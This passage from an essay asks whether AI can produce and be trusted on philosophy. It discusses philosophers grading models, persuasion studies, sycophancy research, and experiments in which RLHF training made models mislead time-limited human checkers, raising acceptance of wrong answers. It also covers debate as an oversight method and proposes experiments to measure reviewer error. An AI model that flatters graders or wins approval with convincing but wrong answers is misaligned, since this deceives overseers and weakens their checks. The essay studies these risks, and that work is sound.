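Shulman's plan for philosophy would have people trust this kind of pattern, because it links skill at checkable questions to a view on an uncheckable one. But the pattern has at least two explanations. Better reasoners may be more likely to see that evidential decision theory is correct, or the training that made some models more capable may also have made them favor it. Surveys of philosophers have found more support for taking both boxes than for taking one, so the more capable models were more likely to favor the answer that fewer philosophers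 support. The scores, which come from models that are now two years old, don't show whether that answer is right.

Cooper and colleagues' critiques test how well models judge arguments, but tests of how well models write philosophy are hard to find. Bentham's Bulldog thinks current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but not as well as doctoral students. This is one philosopher's impression, not based on a sample of answers or checked by a second grader. Bentham's Bulldog also thinks a future model could outdo the best philosophers at stating claims precisely and finding objections without gaining any new ability to settle the hardest questions. Such a model would look brilliant to graders, but its conclusions might be no more reliable.

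Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that philosophers know some things that aren't obvious, such as that logical positivism is false. A simple version of logical positivism holds that a statement has meaning only if experience can verify it or it is true by definition, but that claim itself meets neither condition. Developers could train a model only on text written before anyone made this objection, then see whether it finds the flaw. A set of such cases would measure philosophical discovery better than any test of whether models can repeat objections they have read. But philosophers agree on few such cases, and a model trained on so little text might fail because it lacks general ability.

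### Persuasion, flattery and debate

The plan to have philosophers grade AI, and then have AI grade its successors, depends on graders who reward sound reasoning. AI is now very good at persuading people by other means. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money. Persuading people doesn't necessarily mean misleading them, since true arguments persuade people too. But if AI can make almost any conclusion convincing, a reader persuaded by its case for a theory of fairness has learned less about the theory than she would from an equally convincing human.

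Training on people's approval can make this worse. Sharma and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with their view to a correct one. A model trained on such preferences will learn to agree with people. This is a particular danger in philosophy, where a grader who has defended a position for twenty years may mistake agreement for insight.

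In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models to win human approval, then gave people a few minutes to check each answer. The researchers knew which answers were right. Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long passage and by 18 points on programming problems.

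Suppose half of all arguments submitted in a field are unsound, and a reviewer accepts 80 per cent of the sound ones and 40 per cent of the unsound ones. A third of the arguments she accepts are then unsound. If training raises the acceptance rate for unsound arguments to 64 per cent, that share rises to 44 per cent, although the submissions are no worse than before and she is no less careful.

The people in this experiment had little time, and a philosopher who spends a month on an argument should do better. Still, the experiment is the most direct evidence for the main fear of Bowkis and his co-authors, that training on approval leaves in place the errors people miss. Its tasks had known answers, so the researchers could count those errors.

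Debate has given more encouraging results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked people questions about a story they weren't allowed to read. Two copies of a model that had read it argued for different answers. People chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

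The two experiments suggest that persuasive skill is dangerous mainly when only one side has it. When two equally skilled debaters disagree, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The debaters in this experiment could also quote from the story, so the judge could check their arguments against the text. Two systems debating whether a copied mind deserves its own share of space would have no such text. They could expose each other's contradictions, but if both positions were consistent, the judge would have to rely on her own intuitions and would favor the debater who appealed to them better.

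### Whether the skill carries over, and how to find out

Some of AI's mathematical skill will probably carry over to philosophy, because finding a gap in an argument is much the same task in both, and AI now does it at the highest level in mathematics. But nobody has shown that AI's judgement about which premises to accept improves as its proofs do. The unreadable manuscripts and the rejected research projects both suggest that AI can excel at the scored part of a job while doing the rest poorly.

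There is even less evidence that people can judge such work. In experiments where the correct answers were known, people did well in some conditions and badly in others, and none of these experiments tested professional philosophers with plenty of time.

Researchers could start with mathematics. They would take AI-written proofs they had confirmed were sound, change a step in half of them so that the argument fails, and ask mathematicians to judge them all without a computer's help. The results would show how well experts assess a long AI argument by reading it, which is the only way to assess one in philosophy. A Lean proof alone would not be enough to confirm that a written proof is sound, because the two may differ.

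In the main experiment, philosophers and AI systems would write papers on the same conceptual questions, and editors would put all the papers into one style to hide who wrote them. A first set of reviewers would get a day with each paper and decide whether to accept it. A second panel would get a week and be paid for every serious flaw that the panel as a whole confirmed. Researchers would then compare how often the first reviewers accepted flawed AI papers with how often they accepted flawed human ones.

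If the true rates were 40 per cent for AI papers and 20 per cent for human ones, the researchers would need about 80 flawed papers of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If half of all papers had a serious flaw, they would have to review about 320 papers. At six days per paper, this would take one expert between eight and nine years. That would be a major expense for a university department, but it is small compared with the $100 million Forethought wants to spend on running models.

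Researchers could also use the same papers to estimate how closely skill on checkable questions tracks skill on the rest, the correlation on which Shulman's plan depends. They would rank the AI systems twice, once by the second panel's verdicts and once by scores on mathematics and forecasting. They would need many systems of about the same age, because newer models are better at nearly everything, and mixing old and new would make the two skills look more closely linked than they are. With ten systems, a measured correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.2 to 0.9. With 50, the range would narrow to about 0.3 to 0.7. Developers could supply that many by training variants of one model with different rules for reasoning.

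The second panel would also miss some flaws, especially those that follow from assumptions its members share. Researchers could estimate how many by including strategic questions that will be answered within a few years, such as how courts will handle AI-written evidence, and comparing the panel's verdicts with what happens. Questions about fairness would have no such check, so the number of flaws the panel found would be a minimum.
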